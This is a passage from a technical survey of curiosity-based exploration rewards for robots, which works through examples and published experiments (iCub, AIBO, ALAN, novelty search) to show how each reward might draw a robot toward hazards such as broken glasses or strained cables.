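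### Judging an outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues explain their method with a bet on a hidden die. Someone bets on six and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards they can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which fully explains it. They already understand the game, so another bet would teach them nothing.

To compute the reward, the method uses two networks. After each event, one infers a hidden variable z that represents whatever chance contributed, and the other tries to reconstruct the outcome from the previous state, the action and z. The reward is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows if z contains information about the state and action. Without the penalty, z could copy the outcome, and the reconstruction would be perfect even if the model had learned nothing.

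In a small maze, an agent's view filled with random pixels whenever it chose to do nothing. An agent with an ordinary prediction-error reward chose that action endlessly, while the hindsight agent explored as well as it did without noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, with randomness added to the controls, the hindsight agent found most of the rooms, while the ordinary agent made almost no progress on curiosity alone.

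### Curiosity-Critic

The most recent of the four remedies is *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, April 2026). It starts from the total improvement in the model's predictions across everything the agent has visited. When this improvement is summed over training, most of the terms cancel, and each visit contributes the model's error at the time minus the error that will remain on the same transition at the end of training. That final error isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the error left after each update. The reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate.

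Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 zeros and ones, and each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The best possible prediction for a random pattern is 0.5 everywhere, which is wrong by 0.5 in all 200 places, so the length of the error is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent starts in the random half and takes 35,000 steps.

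The critic came within 5 per cent of the true noise floor by step 400, long before the world model had finished learning. Over the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9 per cent of its time in the learnable half. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error stopped visiting that half within the first few thousand steps. Several curiosity rewards led to higher final errors on the learnable cells than random movement did. The average error was 1.86 with the critic, 2.35 with random movement and 7.11 with plain prediction error. RND's error was 2.22 when its input was the agent's position, but 6.84 when its input was the pattern on the cell.

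The grid is a clean test of the reward, but it is much simpler than a robot's table. Each cell is either perfectly learnable or pure noise, while a spill is partly learnable and partly noise. Bhaskara and Wang have not tested the method in high-dimensional settings.

The critic's estimate also includes any error that the model is too limited to remove. This is useful for the bunch of keys, because the robot would move on even though the keys are predictable in principle. It also means that upgrading to a larger model could lead the robot to practise spills again, because the final error would fall.

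### How the remedies compare

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compares two of these remedies with older rewards. Its baseline results deserve some caution because the paper proposes a rival method based on learning progress. In a simulated car task where one action produced random observations, this noise cut the share of states visited by 33.1 per cent for ensemble disagreement, 60.0 per cent for noise subtraction and 85.9 per cent for inverse-dynamics curiosity. The paper also found that noise subtraction favours random events early in training, before its noise estimates settle, which is when most breakages are still new to a robot.

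### A jar of beans and a glass

All four remedies lower the reward for randomness that the robot cannot learn to predict. To see how this affects hazards, suppose the robot's arm can shake a sealed jar of beans, which is harmless, or knock a glass off a stand. The beans land in a new arrangement after every shake, and the robot has shaken the jar so often that its only remaining prediction error is irreducible noise, with a squared error of 100. The robot has never knocked over the glass, and its model predicts that the glass will survive, when in fact it always breaks. The scattering of the pieces also contributes 100 of irreducible noise, but the wrong prediction about breaking adds another 400.

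Assume that each breakage halves the distance between the model's prediction and the average outcome, so the learnable part of the squared error falls to a quarter each time. Each broken glass is replaced with a new one, and the table shows the reward for each glass in turn. The noise-free columns are calculated for a perfect remedy that subtracts exactly 100.

| Attempt | Jar, plain error | Glass, plain error | Jar, noise removed | Glass, noise removed |
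|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 125 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 100 | 106 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 100 | 102 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that pushing a harmless, unfamiliar block earns 5. With plain error, breaking a glass always earns more than 100, so the robot never has a reason to stop. With the noise removed, it breaks four glasses and then turns to the block. The remedy keeps the robot from breaking glasses indefinitely, but the first glass still earns 80 times as much as the block.

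The remedy could even make the first breakage happen sooner. A robot rewarded for plain error might settle on the jar before it touched the glass, because each shake gives a reward of 100. Once shaking the jar gives no reward, the robot has more reason to try other things, including the glass. Bhaskara and Wang's agent similarly left the random half of the grid for the learnable half.

Real remedies depart from this ideal, and the departures matter most on first visits. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that noise estimates may be unreliable for data unlike anything the model has seen. If the network predicted no noise from the glass, the first breakage would earn the full 500. Curiosity-Critic is designed to keep rewarding learnable surprises, and its ideal reward for a fully deterministic event is the whole prediction error. The same is true of the hindsight method. Jarrett and colleagues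 say that someone who does not know how the betting game works could learn by placing more bets. Likewise, a robot that does not know how glass breaks could learn by breaking more of it.

Ensemble disagreement behaves differently before the first accident. If all five models have trained only on objects that survive a knock, they may all predict that the glass will survive too, in which case the reward is zero. After one accidental breakage, the reward can jump. If each model trains on a random sample drawn with replacement and as large as the full data set, it has about a 37 per cent chance of missing any particular example, so about two of the five would not have trained on the breakage. If the other three predicted it perfectly, the reward for knocking over the next glass would be 0.6 × 0.4 × 400, or 96. A robot rewarded for disagreement might therefore start seeking out a hazard only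 after an accident has revealed it.

Whether a short-lived attraction is acceptable depends on the harm the robot does before it loses interest. Breaking four glasses is tolerable in a laboratory, but hitting a person's hand four times would be a serious failure. The attraction also lasts longer when the hazard is rare. If a glass broke on only one knock in fifty, the robot would need about 200 knocks to collect four examples.

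*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) helps explain why better noise estimates cannot solve this problem. It divides the value of a learner's situation into the value of the information it has gathered and the value of its physical state given what it knew at the start. Walking near an icy cliff edge has a low physical value if it always carries a high chance of injury, whatever the walker might learn there. The paper classifies prediction error, visit counts and information gain as signals of the value of information only. The noisy-TV remedies improve that signal by removing noise that looks like information. But the first broken glass is informative, so an accurate signal will still favour it.

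Rewarding robots for avoiding surprise is not a general solution either. Lidayan and colleagues note that such rewards suit environments where unpredictable events tend to be dangerous, but lead agents to stare at a wall in safe ones. At the table, a robot with this reward would probably leave the block alone as well as the glass.

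## Learning progress and information gain on real robots

The remedies in the previous section estimate how much of a prediction error is noise and reward the rest. Learning progress avoids that estimate by rewarding an activity according to how fast its prediction errors are falling, so an activity with large but steady errors gets no reward. Information gain, which is closely related, rewards each observation according to how much it changes the model's estimates. Researchers have run both on physical robots for hours or days, so there is some evidence of what such robots did to their surroundings and to themselves.

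### Measuring the fall in error

Switching between activities makes a robot's learning progress harder to measure. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a robot facing a television that shows only static. If its system compares each prediction error with the previous one, the robot can earn reward by opening and closing its eyes, because the error falls every time the eyes close even though the robot has learned nothing.

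Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC) compares prediction errors only between similar situations. It divides the robot's experience into regions, each covering a range of sensor readings and actions. It therefore compares an error made with the eyes closed to earlier errors made with the eyes closed, and measures no drop. IAC starts with one region and splits it once it holds more than 50 examples, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each side as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Before every move, the system considers a set of candidate actions and picks the one whose region's errors have recently fallen the most. About one action in five is random.

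Baranes and Oudeyer (2009), in *R-IAC*, a revised version of the system, define learning progress over the latest ζ examples in a region:

LP = (sum of the errors in the older half − sum of the errors in the newer half) / ζ

The table applies this to three activities, with invented errors and ζ = 10.

| Activity | Average error, older five | Average error, newer five | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
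| Pushing a cup, already mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaking a jar of beans | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Lifting a jug | 60 | 40 | 10 |

The robot would lift the jug until its predictions stopped improving. It would leave the cup and the beans alone because its prediction errors for them are flat. A student project at Swarthmore College, *Curiously Adaptive Growing Intelligent Neural Gas*, found this behaviour in a physical robot dog in front of a monitor. The dog watched circles that moved predictably and ignored those whose movements it couldn't learn, although the system still had trouble with real sensor data.

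The learning progress formula has no term for harm, so a robot that gets steadily better at predicting how cups break earns reward until it has learned what it can.

### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues tested IAC on a Sony AIBO, a small four-legged robot. They put it on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash, and the robot learned to do both. The designers had supplied the biting and bashing movements in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that curiosity leads to rough behaviour.

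*Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Real World Sensorimotor Skills with Developmental Constraints* (Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan, 2013) describes these movements. To bash, the robot swung a foreleg, and the learning system set the strength and angle of the swing. To bite, it crouched with its mouth open and then closed it, and the system set how far it crouched. It could also turn its head, which determined where a bite landed. Conventional control software turned these settings into motor commands. The experimenters blocked the back legs so that the robot could not walk. In a later version, the robot could also make sounds, and a second robot imitated them.

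At first the robot acted at random and rarely affected anything. In the 2004 run, it then mostly looked around for a while, and after that it bit and bashed without facing the toys. Later it turned towards the toys but did not match the movement to the toy. Finally it bit the toy it could bite and bashed the one it could bash. It sometimes did this 30 times as often as it would have by choosing actions at random. The order of these stages varied between runs, but most runs ended with the robot using the right movement on the right object.

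Learning progress therefore drew the robot to contact with objects, as prediction error had done in simulation. But the robot had little reason to use more force than it needed. Its movement sensor detected only whether something moved, so a hard blow that set the toy swinging produced the same reading as a gentle one. Oudeyer and colleagues measured which movements the robot chose and what its sensors detected, but not how hard it struck. The toy it bashed hung from a support, so the toy could swing back without anyone resetting the scene.

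In the version with two robots, the learner tried for a while to bite the other robot. It later stopped because the other robot was out of reach, so its attempts had no effect and there was nothing to learn from them. If the second robot had been within reach and had reacted to being bitten, biting it might have offered as much learning progress as biting the toy.

IAC also based each choice only on the reward for the next action, so it could not plan the sequences of moves that lead to many of the worst accidents at a table.

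### A humanoid rewarded for information

The iCub is a child-sized humanoid robot whose joints are partly driven by cables. In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (2014), Frank, Leitner and colleagues gave it a reward for information gain and a learner that could plan ahead. The learner worked with a grid of poses. For one arm, they took three shoulder joints and the elbow and set each at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its range, which gives 3⁴ = 81 poses. From each pose the arm could try to move to 16 neighbours, for a total of 1,296 actions.

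An action did not always end in the intended pose, because a control layer called MoBeE protected the robot at all times. It moved the joints according to

M q̈ + C q̇ + K(q − q*) = Σ fᵢ(t)

where q is the list of joint positions, q* the target pose, and M, C and K are constants for mass, damping and stiffness. Without the right-hand side, the arm would move to the target as if a spring were pulling it there. The terms fᵢ are forces that the software calculates from a geometric model of the robot. They push the arm away from collisions, joint limits and positions that would overstretch a cable. If they are strong enough, the arm comes to rest somewhere else.

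The world model counted where each action had ended. Let T be the estimated probabilities of the possible end poses before a trial, and P the estimates after it. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

R = Σ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Tⱼ)

Here the same quantity measures how far one trial moved the model, rather than the distance between a model and the truth as in the noisy-TV calculation. The system begins each action with two counts for staying put and one for reaching the target, so T is (2/3, 1/3). It then adds an imaginary success, which changes the distribution to P = (1/2, 1/2) and gives a reward of ½ ln(3/4) + ½ ln(3/2) = 0.0589. Every action starts with this reward, which gives the robot a reason to try each one at least once.

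How the reward then falls depends on what happens when the robot tries the action.

| | Always reaches the target | Always ends in the same other pose | Ends in a new pose each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.0589 | 0.0589 | 0.0589 |
| First trial | 0.0201 | 0.0487 | 0.0487 |
| Second trial | 0.0095 | 0.0196 | 0.0398 |
| Third trial | 0.0052 | 0.0103 | 0.0333 |

The last two values in the right-hand column follow from the formula. Frank and colleagues print 0.0345 and 0.0283 instead, but this doesn't change the order of the columns.

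The information-gain reward for an unpredictable action also fades eventually, once the action stops producing new end poses, but much more slowly than the reward for a reliable action. If an action has K equally likely outcomes, the average reward after n trials is roughly (K − 1)/2n², whereas the reward for an action that always reaches its target falls roughly as 1/n³. By these estimates, the reward drops below 0.0001 after about 20 trials for a reliable action and about 135 for one with five equally likely outcomes. A robot that always chooses the action with the largest remaining reward would therefore try the unpredictable action about seven times as often as the reliable one.

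### The arm and its cables

In the first experiment, one arm moved in free space for about 12 hours and 4,000 moves while the rest of the robot stayed still. Frank and colleagues compared the curious learner with one that chose at random and one that always picked the action it had tried least from its current pose. The curious learner covered the possible actions fastest and spread its attempts more evenly than the others, apart from a few actions that it repeated many times.

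Those few actions ran the arm into its limits, particularly those set by the lengths of the shoulder cables. Frank and colleagues warn that a controller that does not avoid these limits and collisions with the robot's own body "can and will break the iCub's cables". The arm kept repeating these actions because they ended in unexpected poses and so produced more reward than ordinary moves.

This result is good evidence of a preference for hazardous actions rather than a higher rate of accidents. The formula gives these actions a higher reward than safe ones, so the robot repeated them. The preference was also stronger than it would have been if a limit always had the same effect. Some blocked actions reliably ended in one unintended pose, but others reached the target only some of the time, even though nothing around the arm had changed, so a fixed limit can act as a source of randomness.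 Frank and colleagues attribute this variation to the mechanics and control electronics of a light, cable-driven robot.

The protective layer kept the cables intact, but it also helped make the limits attractive. Its forces pushed the arm away from the target, which made the outcome surprising. The layer also let the arm repeat the attempt and collect more reward, whereas the first broken cable would otherwise have ended the experiment.

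A robot like this relies on its protection far more often than one that explores evenly. Spreading 4,000 moves evenly over 1,296 actions gives about three attempts at each. If, for illustration, the protection failed once in 1,000 attempts at a limit, three attempts would carry a 0.3 per cent chance of damage and 100 attempts would carry nearly 10 per cent. Engineers should therefore not use random movement to estimate how often a curious robot's safety layer will have to act.

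### The table and the unseen torso

For the second experiment, Frank and colleagues placed the iCub in front of a work table and let it move both arms and its torso. They calculated that a single learner for all these joints would have faced 531,441 poses. At about ten seconds per move, the rate in these experiments, visiting each pose once would take two months. They instead used three separate learners, one for each arm and one for the torso, and none had access to the others' positions.

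When the torso was upright, an arm could reach all its poses. When the robot leaned forward, its shoulders were closer to the table, and some of the same arm movements hit it. An arm learner had no information about the torso, so the same action from the same arm pose sometimes worked and sometimes ended in one of several other poses, as if the table had moved.

After 18,000 moves, or a little over two days, the robot most often chose to lower its arms and lean forward, which brought its hands to the table. The rewards for these actions faded the slowest. The robot alternated between general exploration, its own arm limits and the table as the rewards for each declined.

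It is less clear how hard or how often the hands touched the table. Frank and colleagues write that the hands hit the table and that the robot began to touch it frequently. But they also show the protective layer pushing the hands away from the surface, and describe the low arm poses as bringing a hand or elbow within two centimetres of it. Some of the reported touches may therefore have been near misses.

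The arms were drawn to the table largely because their learners had no information about the torso. If each learner had received the torso's position, it could have learned that a given movement fails when the robot leans forward and works when it stands upright. The outcomes would have become more predictable and the extra reward would probably have faded sooner, although the learner would also have had many more combinations to try. A reading of the torso's position would help in the same way the force sensor did with the opaque jug.

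A person near the robot could have the same effect as the table. If an arm learner has no data on where the person is standing, an information-gain reward would be higher for reaching into the shared space than for reaching into empty space.

### Planning around the table afterwards

The model that the iCub built while repeatedly approaching the table could later help the robot stay away from it. Frank and colleagues explain that a designer can switch off the curiosity reward, put a reward on a goal pose and recalculate the best route. The new plan would tend to avoid regions where actions often fail. They present this as a consequence of the method and do not report testing it with the table.

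A small example shows how this works and where it stops working. The goal pays 1, and each move multiplies the value by a discount factor of 0.9. A detour of three reliable moves is worth 0.9³, or 0.73. A direct move past the table reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise leaves the arm where it was, so it can try again. Its value is

V = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

If the direct move works one time in five, its value is 0.64 and the robot takes the detour. If it works half the time, its value is 0.82 and the robot goes past the table, hitting it or relying on its protective layer in half the attempts. The robot takes the detour only because failed moves waste time, and the calculation includes no penalty for a collision.

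The iCub's model contains a record of where movements go wrong, so a designer could attach a penalty to those places before giving the robot a task. This is an advantage over a curiosity reward that leaves nothing reusable. However, the robot would first have to run into those places, under protection, to produce the record.

### Estimating progress from few trials

Learning progress is the difference between two averages, and on a real robot both averages come from small samples. In *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration* (2012), Pape, Oddo and colleagues trained a robotic finger to tap and slide on surfaces. They estimate that learning on hardware has to work with about 100 to 1,000 samples, while machine-learning methods often need more than 10,000 even for the simplest tasks.

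With so few samples, noise can look like progress. Suppose that the error from shaking the jar of beans averages 100, with a standard deviation of 100 between shakes, and that the true progress is zero. The progress estimate has a standard deviation of 100/√ζ, which is 50 for a window of four shakes. About one estimate in six would exceed 50, and the robot would go back to the jar even though it had made no progress there. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 would take a window of 400 shakes, which could use up most of the robot's practice time.

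A longer window also delays the robot in noticing that it has finished learning. In the earlier example of the glass, the error fell from 500 to nearly 100 within a few breakages. If the robot keeps breaking glasses as long as its estimated progress exceeds 5, the rate available from some harmless activity, it breaks seven glasses with a window of four. With a window of 20, it breaks 22, because the large error from the first glass stays in the older half of the comparison long after the robot has learned how glass breaks. With a perfect noise-removing reward and the same cut-off, it stopped after four glasses. Learning progress works well with permanent randomness, but it can prolong a hazard that the robot could have learned about quickly.

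The robot also needs examples from each region before it can estimate learning progress there. Oudeyer and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that this is circular, since the robot has to explore a region to find out whether it is worth exploring. In the two-robot version of the play-mat experiment, the motor settings had six dimensions. Dividing each into three ranges gives 729 combinations, and making 25 attempts at each, at two and a half seconds per attempt, would take nearly 13 hours. The actual experiments lasted about half a day, so a robot that sampled evenly would have spent the whole time working out where to practise.

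The first attempts at a hazardous activity are the problem, because a robot must handle a knife several times before it can measure its progress at handling it, whatever formula it uses. The initial contact often comes from the random actions that these systems include, typically set at 30 per cent in R-IAC. R-IAC also has a mode that combines learning progress with a search for the least predictable areas, which partly restores the attraction to large errors.

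Oudeyer and colleagues conclude that a designer must also decide what the robot should not explore at all. They suggest limiting the robot to a set of built-in movements, releasing its abilities in stages and having people guide it. Their aim was to make learning feasible in the time available, but the same restrictions can prevent accidents, since an AIBO with blocked back legs, for example, cannot walk off a table.

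Wear changes the robot while the system is trying to measure improvement. In Pape and colleagues' robotic finger, the soft covering became stuck inside the touch sensor after intensive use, and some channels gave less consistent readings than others. They used the three best channels. Their reward responded to any change in how reliably the finger performed a skill, whether for better or worse, because either change meant that the skill had not yet settled. With such a reward, a worn joint or failing sensor could lead the robot to practice the damaging movements more, although Pape and colleagues do not report that this happened. Rewarding only improvement would avoid the initial attraction to those movements, but it could still reward the robot for relearning a skill that the damage had spoiled.

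### Information gain in a 2025 simulation

More recent work supports information gain as a way to learn faster. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained a simulated robot with two wheels and an arm to follow commands such as "push left" for objects of various shapes and colours. The robot received a reward for success, a bonus for varied movements and, in some versions, a curiosity reward for how much each new observation changed the model's internal estimates. It trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands. When the curiosity reward covered all its senses and the spoken feedback, it succeeded at 85.1 per cent of the commands it had never practised, compared with 41 per cent without curiosity. Doubling the training time without the curiosity reward raised success to 80.8 per cent, so curiosity mainly made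 learning faster.

On a physical robot, learning the same skill in half the time could mean less wear and fewer accidents overall, even if curiosity caused more contacts per hour. The simulation cannot show which effect is larger. Tinker and colleagues' robot had touch sensors on its body and arm, and the curiosity reward covered their readings, so unexpected contact could earn reward directly. But the study measured how often the robot carried out commands successfully, and the simulated robot had no cables to break. The iCub experiments remain more informative about what an information-gain reward does near a real mechanical limit.

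## Novelty search, visit counts and rewards for changing the scene

Learning progress and information gain both depend on a model of what the robot's actions will do. Rewards for novelty and for changing the scene can work without one, so they can reward a robot for breaking a cup even if it has no model of how cups break.

### An archive of outcomes

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe novelty search, which evolves a population of robot controllers. Each controller runs for a limited time, and the system records a short description of the result, such as where the robot ended up. The controllers with the most unusual results become the parents of the next generation, whether or not they came any closer to a goal. The novelty score of a result x is its average distance to the k most similar results on record:

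ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest result. The record consists of the current population and an archive of past results that scored above a threshold when they first occurred.

Suppose an arm pushes a cup along a 60-centimetre table. The description is the cup's resting place, k is 2, the threshold is 2, and the archive holds resting places of 10, 12, 15 and 18 centimetres. If the cup falls off, the camera records where it stops on the floor.

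| Result, in order | Two nearest on record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cup stops at 14 cm | 15 and 12 | (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 |
| First fall, to 90 cm | 18 and 15 | (72 + 75) / 2 = 73.5 |
| Second fall, to 88 cm | 90 and 18 | (2 + 70) / 2 = 36 |
| Third fall, to 92 cm | 90 and 88 | (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 |

The first fall scores 49 times as much as the push to 14 centimetres. A push that left the cup at 25 centimetres would score 8.5, so the search would favour the first two falls over it but not the third. With a larger k, the search favours falls for longer, because each new fall's nearest neighbours still include distant results in which the cup stayed on the table.

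Lehman and Stanley illustrate novelty search with a two-legged robot learning to walk. Its first attempts mostly end in falls, and novelty search rewards any new way of falling. They argue that after a few different falls, the robot can only earn more reward by staying upright for longer. In a physics simulation, novelty search produced controllers that walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, significantly further than controllers evolved for distance.

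That argument assumes that a cup can fall in only a few distinguishable ways, but there may be many. After the three falls in the table, a harder shove that sent the cup to 200 centimetres would score 109, more than the first fall did. The archive would then reward increasingly violent shoves until the cup reached a wall.

Lehman and Stanley found a similar weakness in a simulated maze, where novelty was judged by the robot's final position. Novelty search solved the enclosed maze in 39 of 40 runs. When they removed two outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100, probably because a robot could always earn a reward by stopping somewhere new in the empty space outside. A robot that pushes a cup off a table can likewise earn easy rewards as the cup lands in new places on the floor. A raised rim would keep the cup on the table and might also make the practice more useful.

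### What the description leaves out

Whether novelty search favours falls depends on how the system describes behaviour. Suppose it records where the gripper stops instead of where the cup does, and the archive again holds 10, 12, 15 and 18 centimetres. A push that ends with the gripper at 14 centimetres scores 1.5 whether the cup stays upright or rolls off the table. Falls no longer earn extra novelty, but they aren't penalised either, so the search will keep any controller that reaches a new gripper position, even if it knocks the cup down.

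Describing behaviour in less detail may barely hurt performance. Lehman and Stanley divided their maze into grids of 24 different sizes and treated all final positions within a square as identical. Only the two coarsest grids, with 4 and 16 squares, noticeably affected the search. They suggest treating behaviours as the same if they differ only in ways unrelated to the goal. If the aim is to learn where a cup can go, a designer could reasonably ignore how many pieces it breaks into.

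Novelty search works less well when it groups together results that differ in important ways. When Lehman and Stanley described each result only by its distance from the maze's exit, robots in entirely different places counted as the same if they were equally far from it, and the success rate fell to 11 runs in 40.

Adding detail to the description can draw the robot toward a new hazard. If a designer included peak contact force just to keep track of it, force would become another dimension for the search to cover. A blow twice as hard as any on record would then score highly even if the cup stopped in a familiar place. Logging the force separately would be safer.

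### Minimal criteria

Minimal-criteria novelty search, a 2010 extension of novelty search, excludes results that fail a basic requirement. In two maze experiments, it evolved solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or goal-guided search. *Constrained Novelty Search*, which builds on this method, points out that robot control comes with engineering constraints and explains why novelty search needs its own way of handling them. An ordinary evolutionary method can subtract a penalty from a controller's performance score, but novelty search selects controllers differently, so many such techniques do not carry over directly.

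At the table, the criterion might require the cup to end upright on the tabletop. A controller that drops the cup then cannot become a parent, however unusual the fall. The criterion removes the reward for dropping the cup, but it has three limitations on a physical robot.

The system can apply the criterion only after the attempt, when the cup has already fallen. A failed attempt in a simulator uses some computing time, but on hardware it may break a cup. The criterion also needs a sensor that detects the fall, so it fails in the same cases as a description that omits the fall.

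The third limitation is that the search would favour controllers that push the cup almost off the table. With the original archive, a cup that stops at 59 centimetres, one centimetre from the edge, meets the criterion and scores 42.5, which is close to the highest score available on the table. The offspring of these controllers are slight variations, and many would push the cup off the edge. A criterion with a margin, such as requiring the cup to stop at least 10 centimetres from the edge, would make such accidents rarer.

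### Visit counts

Count-based rewards measure how often something has happened instead of how different it is. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, add a bonus to the task reward:

r⁺(s) = β / √n(φ(s))

Here s is the current state, the function φ groups similar states into categories, n is the number of visits so far to the category containing s, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is β on the first visit, β/2 on the fourth and β/10 on the hundredth.

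If each category covers five centimetres, a cup that stops at 25 centimetres for the first time earns β, and so does a cup that lands on the floor at 90 centimetres for the first time. Novelty search scored these outcomes 8.5 and 73.5. A visit count therefore rewards two unvisited states equally, however far away they are, and a harder shove earns nothing extra unless it moves the cup into another new category.

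The bonus for a fall can also fade within a single attempt, because a visit count goes up at every step, while novelty search scores each attempt once. If the cup lies at 90 centimetres for 20 steps before someone picks it up, the bonus for the next fall to the same stretch of floor starts at β/√21, or about 0.22β. In the archive example, by contrast, the second fall still scored about half as much as the first.

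The bonus for breaking things fades more slowly if the categories used for counting are too fine. Tang and colleagues stress that φ, which assigns states to categories, should separate distant states and merge similar ones. If φ gives every arrangement of broken pieces its own category, each new breakage earns the full bonus β, as would each new frame of static on a screen. If all the arrangements share one category and the robot records one step per breakage, the hundredth breakage earns a tenth of what the first did. The right level of detail is hard to find even in games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Tang and colleagues' agent scored 0 with categories derived directly from pixels, 75 with a learned summary of the screen and 238 with a preset one.

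Counting works poorly for raw images because almost no two are identical. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count derived from a model of how probable each image is. A puddle that resembles earlier puddles would then count as partly familiar. The paper also shows that a bonus based on pseudo-counts leads to at least as much exploration as one based on information gain, the kind of reward that drew the iCub to its cable limits. That result is only about how widely a learner explores, so it gives no reason to expect less contact with hazards.

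Tang and colleagues note that their learner has to reach an unseen state by other means before it can collect a bonus there. As with ensemble disagreement, a robot may therefore have to break its first cup by accident, after which the reward makes it more likely to break another.

### Counting contacts

A reward can count physical contacts directly. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *ContactExplorer*, divide an object's surface into regions and count how often each finger of a robot hand has touched each one. For a hand with F fingers, the contact score is

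S = (1/F) Σ (n + 1)^(−1/2)

where the sum covers the fingers currently touching the object and n is the number of earlier contacts between that finger and that region. One finger of a four-fingered hand scores 0.25 for touching a new region and half that once it has touched the region three times.

A contact registers when the fingertip or another marked point on the finger comes within half a centimetre of the object and the force passes a threshold. Force beyond that threshold doesn't change the score, so the robot gets no direct reward for hitting harder. Liu and colleagues avoided rewards based on force because force readings jump on impact, which makes novelty scores noisy and unstable.

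Liu and colleagues also reward a hand for approaching regions that it has rarely touched. This speeds up learning, but it means the robot no longer has to find new contacts by accident. If the object were a kitchen knife, the blade would count as more regions to touch, and both rewards would favour it once the fingers had touched all of the handle.

The system keeps separate counts for different positions of the object, so that a familiar grip can be worth trying again in a new situation. Tipping a cup over could therefore make every contact with it count as new. But the hand earns contact reward only when it beats its best score so far in the episode, so it cannot collect more by tipping the cup over repeatedly within one episode.

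These consequences follow from the formulas, and Liu and colleagues did not test them with knives or breakable cups. The hands in their experiments also earned a reward for completing assigned tasks, such as retrieving an object from a walled space. On that task, only their method made any progress among those compared.

### Novelty on physical robots

Liu and colleagues had simulated robot hands explore 2,048 copies of the scene at once, then transferred only the resulting skills to real hands. Simulation is useful partly because physical trials take time. Lehman and Stanley's successful runs in the enclosed maze needed about 35,000 attempts on average. At a minute per attempt, a physical robot would have to run continuously for 24 days.

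*SOE* (2025), which presents a method for improving robot policies, reports that exploration based on novelty or curiosity often works poorly in real-world manipulation. The method limits exploration to movements that remain plausible for the task, partly for safety.

Quality-diversity methods, which are related to novelty search, collect many different behaviours that each work well. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022) tested one such method on a real six-legged robot. The robot had learned a repertoire of behaviours in simulation. When it was damaged, it used trial and error to find the behaviours that still worked, and it adapted faster than robots using the comparison methods.

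In that study, the robot has to cope with damage that the search did not cause. The result offers some support for novelty search, since a robot with many ways of walking has alternatives when a leg fails. But it provides no estimate of how often novelty search would break a leg if it ran on hardware from the start.

### A reward for visible change

In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) ran the exploration itself on a physical robot, a Franka arm that practised without an assigned task in two play kitchens, each about a metre wide, deep and high. They reasoned that interesting manipulation usually moves something, so the reward should favour actions that visibly change the scene.

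The robot's own arm changes the image whenever it moves. Mendonca and colleagues therefore trained a model on 200 images to recognise the arm and mask it out. The system compares each masked image with the first one from the same attempt, after blurring to suppress shadows and reflections. It then marks each cell in a 32 by 32 grid as changed or unchanged.

ALAN derives two rewards from this grid, one for the amount of change and one for ensemble disagreement about the change an action will cause. The arm plans its movements inside a world model to increase both. It also learns from the past attempts that caused the most change, which gives the planner a starting point.

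Rewarding the amount of change favours changes that last. Suppose an attempt has 20 steps, as ALAN's did, a cup covers 20 cells, and the reward at each step is the number of changed cells. Moving the cup to an empty spot changes 40 cells, the 20 it used to cover and the 20 it covers now.

| What the arm does | Total over the attempt |
|---|---|
| Moves the cup at step 5 and leaves it there | 16 × 40 = 640 |
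| Moves the cup at step 5 and returns it at step 10 | 5 × 40 = 200 |
| Causes a spill at step 5 that covers 300 cells | 16 × 300 = 4,800 |

Putting the cup back reduces the total by more than two-thirds, so the reward discourages the robot from tidying up within an attempt. The spill earns more than seven times as much as moving the cup. Mendonca and colleagues also tried comparing each image with the one just before it, which would remove the advantage of lasting changes, but found that comparing with the first image led to better exploration. This was probably because the change between consecutive images was too small to detect reliably.

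Mendonca and colleagues describe the amount of change as a constant signal that is independent of what the robot has learned, so a hundredth spill would earn as much reward as the first. Disagreement between the models fades as they learn, but a robot that is also rewarded for change would still have an incentive to cause it.

The mask hides both the robot's movements and any damage to it. A bent finger would therefore earn no reward, whereas the iCub earned one for blocked movements. However, the reward would not discourage the damage either. The mask does not cover people, so a person pulling their hand away from the robot's arm would count as change, although the experiments did not test this.

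### Knives, pots and resets

Mendonca and colleagues tested the arm on six tasks, involving a knife, a cabinet and a hanging pan in one kitchen and a top shelf, a fridge and a pot in the other. The arm made about 100 to 150 attempts at each task, the first 25 of them random. A human operator counted the successful interactions. ALAN did as well as or better than the other methods on five of the six tasks.

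One of those methods was LEXA, an earlier system that explores where its world model is uncertain. The arm took up much of the camera image, and LEXA spent its attempts trying to predict the arm better. It never lifted the knife during exploration. A curiosity reward can therefore keep a robot away from hazardous objects because its own body is harder to predict. Mendonca and colleagues removed that distraction by masking the arm, which made contact with objects more likely.

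After the exploration, the researchers gave the robot images of desired results, such as an open fridge or a lifted knife. The robot searched its past attempts for the closest match and based a new plan on it. The table gives the share of ten trials that succeeded.

| Method | Cabinet | Knife | Fridge | Top shelf |
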